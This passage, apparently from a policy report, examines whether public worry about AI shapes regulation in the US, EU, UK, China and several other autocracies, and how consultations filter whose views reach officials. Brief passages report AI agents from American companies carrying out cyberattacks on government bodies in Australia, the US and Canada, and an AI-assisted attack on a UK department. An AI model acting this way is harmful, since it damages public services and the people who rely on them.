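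The repeal looks much less like a response to opinion. Concern had not fallen, and in the survey that Stanford HAI reports, more Americans expected federal regulation to do too little than to do too much. The thermostatic model would predict more regulation from such opinion, but the repeal reduced it.

Party control is the obvious explanation. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Few people probably voted for him because of that promise, so elections can change AI policy a lot without making it follow public opinion about AI.

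### Overriding the states

The attempts to override state AI laws show how much an outcome can depend on whether politicians have to vote on the issue separately. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it, 99 to 1. Many Republicans who might have accepted the ban as part of a budget bill evidently didn't want to defend it on its own.

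Public opinion may have been part of the reason the ban failed, but state officials from both parties had also objected to it, and it would have taken power away from their governments. The administration tried again in December 2025 with an executive order, which was probably attractive because it didn't need a vote in Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It couldn't cancel those laws itself, so the White House still needed Congress to pass a national framework that would override them.

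### Why Washington turned back towards safety

In 2026 the administration became more interested in the dangers of AI, although public concern had hardly changed in a year. In May, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reported that the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and was exploring ways to set standards. Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give officials early access to new models for national security testing.

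The technology had changed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given selected testers early access to its Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities before anyone connected such systems to critical infrastructure. A model that can find weaknesses in a power company's software is a problem for security officials regardless of public opinion, and one would expect them to respond with national security testing. A government trying to satisfy voters would more likely have started with jobs or electricity bills.

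The reason for the September standards is less clear. The president signed them five weeks before the midterm elections, which suggests that he wanted to be seen doing something about AI. But he may also have been responding to alarming incidents. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a growing number of reports that autumn of AI agents from American companies carrying out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Voluntary standards served both purposes without imposing legal duties that the companies would have fought.

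Rivalry with China put strong pressure on both presidents and hardly let up, so it is a poor explanation for a repeal in one year and a revival of safety policy in the next. It better explains why neither president asked Congress for a licensing system that might slow American companies down, and why both justified their policies partly by the need to stay ahead. Members of Congress have proposed stricter bills, some of which would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026.

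### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 2026 were the first national American elections in which AI was a visible issue. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI.

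Both results make sense if people have strong views on AI but give it little weight. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy. But a local ballot measure covers a single issue, so even a mild opinion on it decides how a person votes.

The 1% figure probably understates AI's role somewhat, because a voter who worried that AI would take their job or raise their electricity bill might well have told the pollster that the economy drove their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

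Local votes on data centers probably overstate how strongly the country as a whole opposes AI. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. But measures usually reach the ballot where somebody has already organised against a project. People also often oppose large buildings near their homes, and many objected to the water and electricity the data centers would use.

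Some of the opposition was nonetheless about AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. He also noted little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that voted for restrictions.

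If voters don't connect either party with strict AI rules, there is little reason to expect a thermostatic reaction. That would help explain why such large changes in federal AI policy had so little effect on Pew's figures.

Politicians did notice the opposition to data centers. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of the projects as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but hadn't seen either governor's private polling. Abbott then lost and Shapiro won, so changing position didn't guarantee victory. The shift is still better evidence of responsiveness than anything in the federal record, because two politicians from different parties moved the same way at the same time on data centers, the part of AI policy that voters could physically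 see.

Money from the AI industry had less effect than its donors hoped. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and investors from Silicon Valley support Leading the Future, a political network that started in 2025 and said it had about $100 million behind it. Much of the industry's spending went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that these super PACs changed tactics as they faced a backlash from voters in both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans they backed lost.

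It was a bad year for Republicans in general, and many who took no AI money lost too, so those defeats alone don't show that the money or the issue hurt the candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress. But showing that either the money or the issue hurt these candidates would require comparing them with similar Republicans in similar districts who had no such backing.

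### State laws

American states have passed many more binding AI rules than Congress has. Colorado adopted a law in 2024 on AI used in important decisions such as hiring, and later delayed it. In 2025, California and New York adopted safety laws for developers of the most powerful models, and Texas banned certain harmful uses of AI. Republicans control Texas and Democrats control Colorado, California and New York, so whether a state legislates doesn't depend on which party controls it, though the content of the law may.

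There is no good evidence that US states with publics more worried about AI legislate more on it, mainly because hardly anyone has measured concern state by state. Pew's 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, or about 70 per state on average. With samples of that size, two states would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before a researcher could be fairly sure the gap wasn't due to chance.

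Researchers often estimate each state's opinion by modeling how opinion varies with age, education and other traits, then applying the results to the state's population. This works well for many issues, but if states differ for reasons the model leaves out, such as a local fight over a data center, the estimates will make their publics look more alike than they are.

Stanford HAI found that "not far enough" was a more common answer than "too far" in all 50 states, which is slight evidence that the publics of states that have done little about AI don't oppose regulation. Differences between states may owe more to their legislatures. California's and New York's sit for much of the year, employ many staff and pass a lot of laws on all subjects, so a fair test would measure whether worried states pass more AI laws than their output on other subjects would predict.

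California also shows how much can depend on one person's judgement. Its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. National concern about AI fell by one point between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys. The content of the bill and the companies' objections to it changed much more than public opinion did.

### The European Union: a law that came before the worry

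The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about 19 months before ChatGPT came out. It had published a white paper on AI the year before, and its president had promised AI legislation when taking office in 2019. Mark and Morison attribute ambitious proposals to rising concern in 2023. That can't explain the origin of the act, though it might explain some of what lawmakers added later.

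Europeans had wanted at least some oversight of AI for years. In 2017, 88% of people in the EU told Eurobarometer, the EU's own opinion survey, that robots and AI needed careful management, though most also had a positive view of these technologies. In 2024, the figure was 84% for a similar question about AI at work. Almost anyone can agree that a new technology needs careful management, so these answers don't show that people wanted a long law with fines. If opinion hardly changed in seven years, it was a background condition for the act and can't explain its timing.

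The biggest change during the act's passage was the addition of duties for general-purpose models. The original proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, for example in hiring or policing, and had no separate duties for models with many uses. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, the European Parliament voted to add some. That November, the French, German and Italian governments pushed for companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The final deal in December kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

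The Parliament, whose members are directly elected, wanted stricter rules, while three national governments with AI companies to protect wanted looser ones. That is roughly what one would expect if voters and industry wanted different rules, but members of the Parliament had also heard the same warnings from scientists as everyone else and had taken strict positions on technology before. Testing whether public worry influenced them would require a survey that asked Europeans the same question before and after ChatGPT's release, in enough countries to show where worry rose most. One could then check whether members from those countries voted for stricter rules.

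Lawmakers then delayed parts of the act before its most important duties took effect. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an update by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that EU legislators reached a provisional deal by May 2026. The delay went against public opinion in the seven member states YouGov polled in autumn 2025, where respondents preferred effective regulation even if it slowed development.

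The delay may not have gone against what people wanted in practice. The technical standards companies needed were late, and someone who wants effective regulation could reasonably accept delaying rules that nobody yet knows how to follow. Most Europeans have probably never heard of these standards, which makes the delay a good example of the quiet politics in which Culpepper expects business to do well.

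The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Early in 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had caused an outcry by making large numbers of such images. The EU acted quickly on this harm, which any voter can understand and few politicians would want to defend, but postponed the law's technical duties.

The EU's record gives little support to the thermostatic model. The model could explain the delay if Europeans had noticed the act, felt that it went far enough and stopped wanting more regulation. YouGov's results show no sign of this, though they don't measure relative preference. Competition with American and Chinese companies is a better explanation, since European leaders became much more worried about growth between 2021 and 2025, and the Commission presented the amendment as a way to simplify rules for business.

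### Britain: a promise without a bill

British policy on AI safety began with diplomacy, when the Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the declaration made there, which China also endorsed, as a political commitment to study the risks together. That year Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests powerful models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers.

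The Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election went further, pledging binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). After Labour won, the pledge became a commitment in its first King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, but about 20 months after the speech there had been neither a bill nor a consultation.

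The government had turned towards growth. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) describes as a vision for making Britain a global leader in AI. By March 2026, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026), building national AI capabilities had overtaken safety as the government's main stated concern. The AI minister told Hersey's publication that the institute needed no extra legal powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

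That position lasted about seven months.

The government's priorities moved away from public opinion during this time. A 2025 poll for the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank that published Gilbert and Zandermann's paper, found that 38% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Milmo (2025), in *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*, reports that the institute urged the government to convince the public of AI's benefits, which would have closed the gap between policy and opinion by changing opinion.

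The King's Speech of May 2026 again had no AI bill. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it did include a bill to let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled real-world settings. Within a week, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact and that one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

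Ministers could wait partly because AI ranked low among the public's concerns. In June 2026, ONS (2026), Britain's national statistics office, found that the issues people named most often were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). As in the United States, some answers about the economy may reflect fear of AI. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment that summer, up 13 points in a year, and that one in three thought AI could put their job at risk.

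### Britain's turn in autumn 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 without a general election. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, thought he would find it hard to balance regional growth against a harsher international environment. At first he changed little on regulation. In early September the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

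Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies had failed to act responsibly, then resigned, and reports emerged of attacks by AI agents. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of such warnings. In another poll, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

Around the time of Labour's autumn conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still saying that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he acknowledged people's anxiety about jobs and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Days later, the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers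 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

Growth remained a priority. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented support for British AI firms and protection from threats as one package. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's safety rules, including the lack of any legal power to halt a model's release. The committee argued that AI wouldn't spread through the economy unless people trusted it.

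In a speech on 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools.

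Worry rose before the government acted, which fits the idea that it was responding to the public, but the content of the policy fits less well. People told pollsters they worried about jobs, fake news and the misuse of their data, while the government's new measures mostly concern cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers its own experts had been describing. Ministers also proposed the inspection powers with little publicity, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to win over worried voters, and the next general election need not take place until 2029.

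Public worry may still have made it easier for Burnham to act on expert advice, because a prime minister risks less by adopting safety measures that he expects voters to approve of. The public would then have had some influence over policy even if the experts chose its content, but that influence would be very hard to detect from outside.

The thermostatic model explains only part of this. It predicts continued worry, because until late 2026 Britain had passed no general rules that could have satisfied public demand. But a government that responded steadily should have begun to close the gap in 2025. British ministers moved the other way and then changed course within a few weeks, as one would expect if incidents and warnings drove the decision.

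### What the cases have in common

All three governments acted against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing such images, and the EU acted against them in its 2026 amendment. Narayan says he banned using AI to make intimate images without consent, as the Labour manifesto had promised. Labour kept that promise but not its promise to regulate the most powerful models.

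This looks like responsiveness on an issue that anyone can understand. But industry had little reason to resist, so the case can't show whether the public would win against serious opposition. The American data-center votes are a better test of that because developers had a great deal to lose, but voters made those decisions themselves.

Three cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Incidents and changes in party control, economic competition and public worry often came within months of one another, and each government made only a handful of major decisions. The cases also aren't independent, because the same companies built the models that alarmed officials in Washington and London, and ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 reached all three publics at almost the same time.

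The United States, Britain and the EU's member states all hold competitive elections, so their histories also can't show how much elections matter. If an autocracy tightened its rules after alarming incidents, or acted first on the harms that caused the most outrage, there would be less reason to think elections caused the same behaviour in these three cases.

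## Case histories: China and other autocracies

China has also changed its AI rules after public outcries, so governments can do this even when they don't have to win elections. But the outcries mostly added to rules that officials already had reasons to write, and party control, companies and experts explain more of what the rules contain than the outcries do.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the text of China's first two AI rules to find where each part came from. He found that President Xi Jinping and other top leaders set a general direction but didn't write the rules. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies had more influence on the details. The most important regulator was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people post online.

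### News feeds and delivery drivers

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, began with a dispute over a news app. Toutiao, made by ByteDance, chose stories to match each reader's interests, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder told a magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't try to teach its readers values. The Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, soon published a rebuttal. In 2017 it criticized recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in April 2018 China's internet regulator, the CAC, ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

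The public had its own reasons to dislike such apps, which carried vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements. In 2016 there was an uproar when a student died after a dubious treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. But Sheehan concludes that the party's main concern was losing its power to decide which news people saw. The final rules support this conclusion, since they require companies to spread "positive energy" and to adjust lists of top searches by hand.

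The same rules also cover a subject unrelated to news, the pay and rest of delivery drivers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98% of the food delivery market, set such tight deadlines that drivers ran red lights and some died. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes. Many commentators thought this only shifted the burden onto customers, and state media joined in the criticism. The following July, seven government agencies told delivery platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one, and the CAC then put protections for drivers into its own rules.

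People who advised on the CAC's draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for these protections. This is more direct evidence of public influence than exists for Biden's 2023 order or Britain's turn towards safety, where researchers have to infer motives from timing. But it applies to only one part of the rules. The CAC had been working on recommendation algorithms since at least 2019 and would almost certainly have regulated them anyway.

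The drivers were also lucky in their timing. Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and regulators were starting to punish large technology companies for other reasons. The market regulator, for example, probably added a ban on using algorithms to stifle competition. An equally strong outcry might have achieved less in a year when leaders wanted to help those companies.

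### Face swaps and the word "deepfake"

Public anger came earlier in the history of China's rules on synthetic media. In February 2019 somebody replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series, and the video spread widely. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed that the civil code ban such uses of a person's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people began to worry about privacy and faked videos. By November the CAC and two other agencies had issued rules that required clear labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning.

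Sheehan thinks those rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao. A commentary reposted by the CAC praised them for meeting "the urgent demands of the broad masses of people". Officials would say that about almost any rule, but the speed and vagueness of these rules are consistent with Sheehan's explanation. The outcry probably affected when the government acted more than whether it acted. The rules also banned using deep learning to spread "fake news", which the party had its own reasons to want, and Chinese state media had been reporting on American research into fake videos since 2018.

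A fuller regulation followed in 2022, and by then companies had more influence. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media. It proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. Party leaders were still using "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term.

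This only partly worked for Tencent. Its report described many harmless uses of the technology, and the CAC's definition was broad enough to cover most of them, including AI-generated text.

The two histories resemble the quiet politics that Culpepper describes in democracies, because specialists settled most of the details out of public view. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and the public sees a draft only after other parts of the government have commented on it.

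### What changed in the 2023 rules

China finished its rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, only eight months after ChatGPT came out. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng compared the draft with the final text, issued that July.

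| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Prevent it from recurring within three months | Stop, remove and report it |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | No fines of its own |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Not mentioned |
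| AI that an organisation doesn't offer to the public | Unclear | Exempt |
| Support for the industry | Less prominent | Three articles encouraging innovation and cooperation |

Most of these changes helped AI companies. Sun and Zeng attribute several of them to comments from legal experts, companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The law firm Cooley notes that the final text also dropped a duty to check users' real identities. But political control didn't loosen in the same way, as the final text extended the duty to uphold "core socialist values" to users and let inspectors demand a company's training data instead of a description of it.

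The public mood doesn't explain the softening. In May 2023, police in the northern city of Baotou reported that a fraudster had used face-swapping on a video call to pose as a man's friend and take 4.3 million yuan from him. A hashtag about AI fraud drew more than 100 million views on Weibo, a social media platform. If the CAC had been following public worry that month, it would probably have made its rules on AI companies stricter, or at least not relaxed them.

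Industrial policy explains it better. At a Politburo meeting in late April, while the draft was still open for comment, Xi called for more attention to developing general AI as well as to preventing risks. An official explanation of the rules, republished by the Fushun government as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists this instruction first among its reasons. It then lists the need for healthy development, given harms such as false information and discrimination, and the need to carry out existing laws. Chinese officials routinely credit Xi, so the order is weak evidence by itself. But the newsletter Pekingnology reported that the premier publicly supported big technology companies the same week the final rules appeared.

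The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final text, including the economic planning agency and the ministries for industry and science. These bodies are responsible for promoting AI, so they had good reason to ask for lighter requirements. Because they wanted much the same things as the companies, it is hard to tell whose objections persuaded the CAC.

### Labels and AI companions

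China's labelling requirements predate the rules of September 2025. China first required labels on fake audio and video in 2019, in rules that followed the outcry over Zao. The 2022 regulation required a watermark on all AI-generated content and a conspicuous label where it might mislead people. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that the 2025 rules took effect on the same day as a national standard with the technical details. Public anger therefore played a part in the first labelling requirement, but it probably does not explain a technical standard six years later.

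The rules on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, seem to owe more to experts. The state had at first encouraged such products. A 2017 national plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and a 2025 policy called for faster development of companion apps (Dong and Wang, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 2026). Officials had stepped in mainly over sexual content. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of the app Zhumengdao over content that harmed minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

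Chinese concern about addiction and suicide came partly from the United States, where a Florida teenager had killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot and his mother sued. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy specialists frequently cited this case, although no incident in China had been as highly publicised. An influential Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, and the CAC published draft rules that December. China had also limited children's use of video games for years, so officials had familiar measures to apply.

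Some Chinese accounts suggest more domestic pressure. The lawyers Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, cite media reports that extreme incidents involving human-like AI services had made regulation more urgent. On the day the rules took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) wrote that concerns about dependency had "fueled calls for tighter regulation". These calls may have come from worried parents or from experts who had read about the Florida case, and the two groups may well have encouraged each other.

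The draft caused heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists and independent commentators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft's definition could have covered nearly every chatbot. The final rules of April 2026 apply only to services that sustain emotional interaction, and exempt customer service bots and work assistants. But they are stricter on children. The draft would have let minors use companion services with a guardian's permission, while the final rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors altogether.

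The combination of a narrower scope and stricter rules for children would suit both AI companies and worried parents, but it doesn't show that either group persuaded the CAC. As in 2023, the CAC wrote the draft alone, and economic agencies joined it for the final version. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the planning agency, the industry ministry and the market regulator among them. Their involvement could explain the narrower scope, but not the stricter rules.

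Many users didn't want this protection. Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot with about 345 million monthly users, stopped offering customised personas on 15 July. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes people mourning chatbots modelled on dead relatives, others angry at losing what they saw as a lover, and some parents who were relieved. Doubao directed its users to another ByteDance app built for companionship, so some attachments may have moved there instead of ending.

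### What Chinese people say about AI

The large online surveys suggest that Chinese people worry less about AI than people in rich democracies do, but that job loss is among their main concerns. In the summer of 2024, complaints that Baidu's driverless taxis were taking work from drivers in Wuhan spread on social media, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to restrict them. Baidu's taxis stayed on the roads, so public sympathy for workers threatened by AI doesn't always get them much help.

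A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces, cited by Just Security, gives parents some reason for concern. More than 20% of the minors tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. The survey measured children's habits, so it doesn't show how many adults worry about them.

Viral topics can't show how many people share a worry, because they over-represent people who spend a lot of time online and survive only if censors leave them alone. If hardly anyone on Weibo is discussing some danger of AI, people may not care about it, or censors may have deleted posts about it.

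The state allows a good deal of criticism of AI companies. Renwu belongs to a state-owned publishing house, and a leading television anchor demanded that delivery platforms treat workers as "people, not machines". The Chinese media also cover some discontent with the government's own rules. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (September 2026) reported that users felt an "emotional void" after the companion rules took effect.

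Organising, or criticising the state's own use of AI, is much riskier. Sheehan observes that China's rules give citizens real protection from companies but not from the party-state. Someone who fears facial recognition in a shopping centre can therefore say so more safely than someone who fears it in a police station. As a result, public opinion and policy may look more closely matched than they are. The complaints that outsiders can see are mostly about companies, and so are the rules, but censorship and fear may be hiding other complaints that the rules do not address.

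### Answering a complaint or hiding it

China's government hid delivery drivers' complaints from the public but also acted on them. Police often detained the leaders of drivers' strikes. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Within months the government was telling platforms to loosen their deadlines. Sheehan considers this a standard approach, in which the state arrests people who organise collective action while dealing with the cause of the anger.

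Official enforcement figures often combine action on problems the public complains about, such as removing a chatbot that sends sexual messages to children, with action that only hides the complaints, such as removing a parent's angry post about the chatbot. Maynard, a blogger, cites a Shanghai campaign against the misuse of AI that removed more than 4.87 million pieces of content and 14,000 companion chatbots, and took action against 18,000 accounts. These totals don't show how much of the content fell into either category.

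To tell whether a new rule reduced AI fraud or the government only hid complaints about it, researchers would need evidence from outside public view. Suppose people write 1,000 posts a week about AI fraud, and a month after the rule only 300 are visible. If researchers save posts as soon as they appear, they can find out whether people now write 300 or still write 950, of which censors delete 650. Police records and private interviews would show whether fraud itself had fallen. If both fraud and the number of posts written had fallen, the rule probably helped. If neither had changed much, the government had only hidden the complaints.

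The delivery case has some evidence of this kind. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan says it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But these accounts come from the companies, and anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling. Injury records or repeated interviews with drivers would be more convincing.

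Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that public anger caused it, because officials can choose which outcries to tolerate. They may have let criticism of the delivery platforms spread because it suited their wider campaign against large technology companies. Researchers could test this by comparing outcries that censors suppressed with similar ones they allowed. If policy changed after both kinds, officials were probably using public anger as information. If it changed only after the ones they allowed, officials may have already decided to act.

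### Other autocracies

Leaders' plans for growth or trade explain much of the AI policy in several other autocracies. Turkey, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, adopted a national strategy for 2021 to 2025 to build skills, data and AI centres. An AI bill proposed in June 2024, which was before parliament when CADE reviewed it, would set principles such as safety and transparency and make companies register some high-risk systems. CADE notes that Turkey often aligns its rules with the EU's to make trade easier. Turkey could therefore end up with rules like those of a European country whose public is worried about AI, although only about a quarter of Turks told Pew they were mainly concerned about it.

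In December 2024 the Politburo of Vietnam's Communist Party made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority, and the legislature passed an AI law a year later. Vietnamese people were among the most optimistic about AI in Public First's poll, so widespread fear probably does not explain the law. But people can be hopeful about AI and still want rules against fraud or fake videos, so some of the law's provisions may be popular.

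Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, announced a new ministry for AI in September 2025 and said he wanted the country to be fully digital within three years. He signed the country's AI law that November. Its ban on social scoring and labeling requirement for AI-generated content resemble parts of the EU's AI Act, so its drafters may have borrowed them from abroad without any demand from the public.

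The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and sees the technology as a way to depend less on oil. Most of its residents are foreigners with no political rights there, so they can put little pressure on the government. People there also gave contradictory answers about regulation in the KPMG survey, so their answers offer the government little guidance.

Public worries may still have influenced particular clauses in these countries, as they did China's clause on delivery drivers. Sheehan could show this because people who had worked on the draft told him why they added the clause. The text of a law or a leader's speech about it wouldn't have been enough to show it.

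## Consultations, officials and lobbying: whose views reach AI policymakers

Public worry about AI can influence policy only if policymakers hear about it. Politicians read polls, but they also invite comments, take advice from experts, and meet lobbyists and donors. The people they hear from in these ways often worry less about AI than the public does, or worry about different things.

### Invitations to comment

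*Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023) covers 68 countries and the EU, and examines how those with a national AI strategy wrote it. By October 2022, 43 had one. Eighteen of these had tried to engage their citizens in it, and 13 had openly invited comments. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay showed how comments had changed the text.

India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru invited comments only after releasing what was in effect the final strategy, too late for the comments to matter much. Participation was also low in most countries. France received 2,407 contributions and Brazil about 1,000, but Britain received 413 and the United States 46. A government can respond to comments without hearing from many ordinary people. Of the four that documented changes, Uruguay received 28 contributions and Germany consulted only organisations.

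These four cases are too few to link responsiveness to elections. All four countries are democracies, but so are most of the 18 that engaged their citizens.

Governments have since asked about more specific questions. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three consultations from 2023 and 2024.

| Country | Subject | Open for | Responses | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
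| Australia | How to manage the risks of AI | Nine weeks | 510 | 36% individuals, 30% firms and trade associations |
| United States | Risks and benefits of AI models that anyone can download | Five weeks | 326 | 74% individuals, 12% firms and trade associations |
| Colombia | A draft plan for ethical and sustainable AI | Nine days | 73 | 58% academics, 25% private sector |

Aaronson and Moreno note that less than 1% of the population responded in each country. Participation was far lower than that figure suggests, at about one Australian in 50,000, one Colombian in 700,000 and one American in a million.

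Australia made the most effort. It held round tables and an online town hall, published an account of what people had said, and set up a temporary expert group after respondents asked for specialised oversight. But the safety guardrails it published in 2024 were either voluntary or only proposed. Colombia released its final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had used relevant contributions, but they found the plan kept the draft's structure and content. The American agency said it had listened to people's concerns but did not explain how they had affected its report.

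Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That may be too harsh on the American agency, because comments can influence officials who never acknowledge it. Anonymous commenters strongly supported downloadable models, and the agency's report recommended leaving them unrestricted for the time being. But large companies such as Meta wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether the anonymous commenters made any difference.

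Consultations have grown since then. In early 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan. However, the president had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development before the White House asked for comments. The government had therefore already chosen its priority, though commenters could still influence the details.

### Why comments differ from public opinion

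Unlike a poll, which samples people whether or not they care about the subject, a consultation gathers views only from those who choose to write. Aaronson and Zable borrow the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that most people sensibly don't spend time on a policy their one comment is unlikely to change. But a company whose product is at stake, a trade association or a campaign group will pay somebody to respond. The American consultation had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and few people without a professional interest would work through all of them.

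Unequal response rates can make a minority view look like the majority view. Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, 6 million want stricter AI rules and 1 million want looser ones. If one in 100,000 of the first group submits a comment, they send 60. If one in 5,000 of the second group does, they send 200. About 77% of the comments then favour looser rules, and an official who followed them would move policy away from what most adults want.

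A campaign group can bias the comments in the opposite direction by persuading its supporters to write. In either case, the number of comments is a poor measure of what people want.

Comments are still useful for identifying specific problems that polls about public worry would miss. An insurance company, for example, can point out that a badly worded definition would cover its ordinary spreadsheets. Australia's government responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others. This is closer to collecting advice than to following public opinion, as is China's comment procedure for its draft rules.

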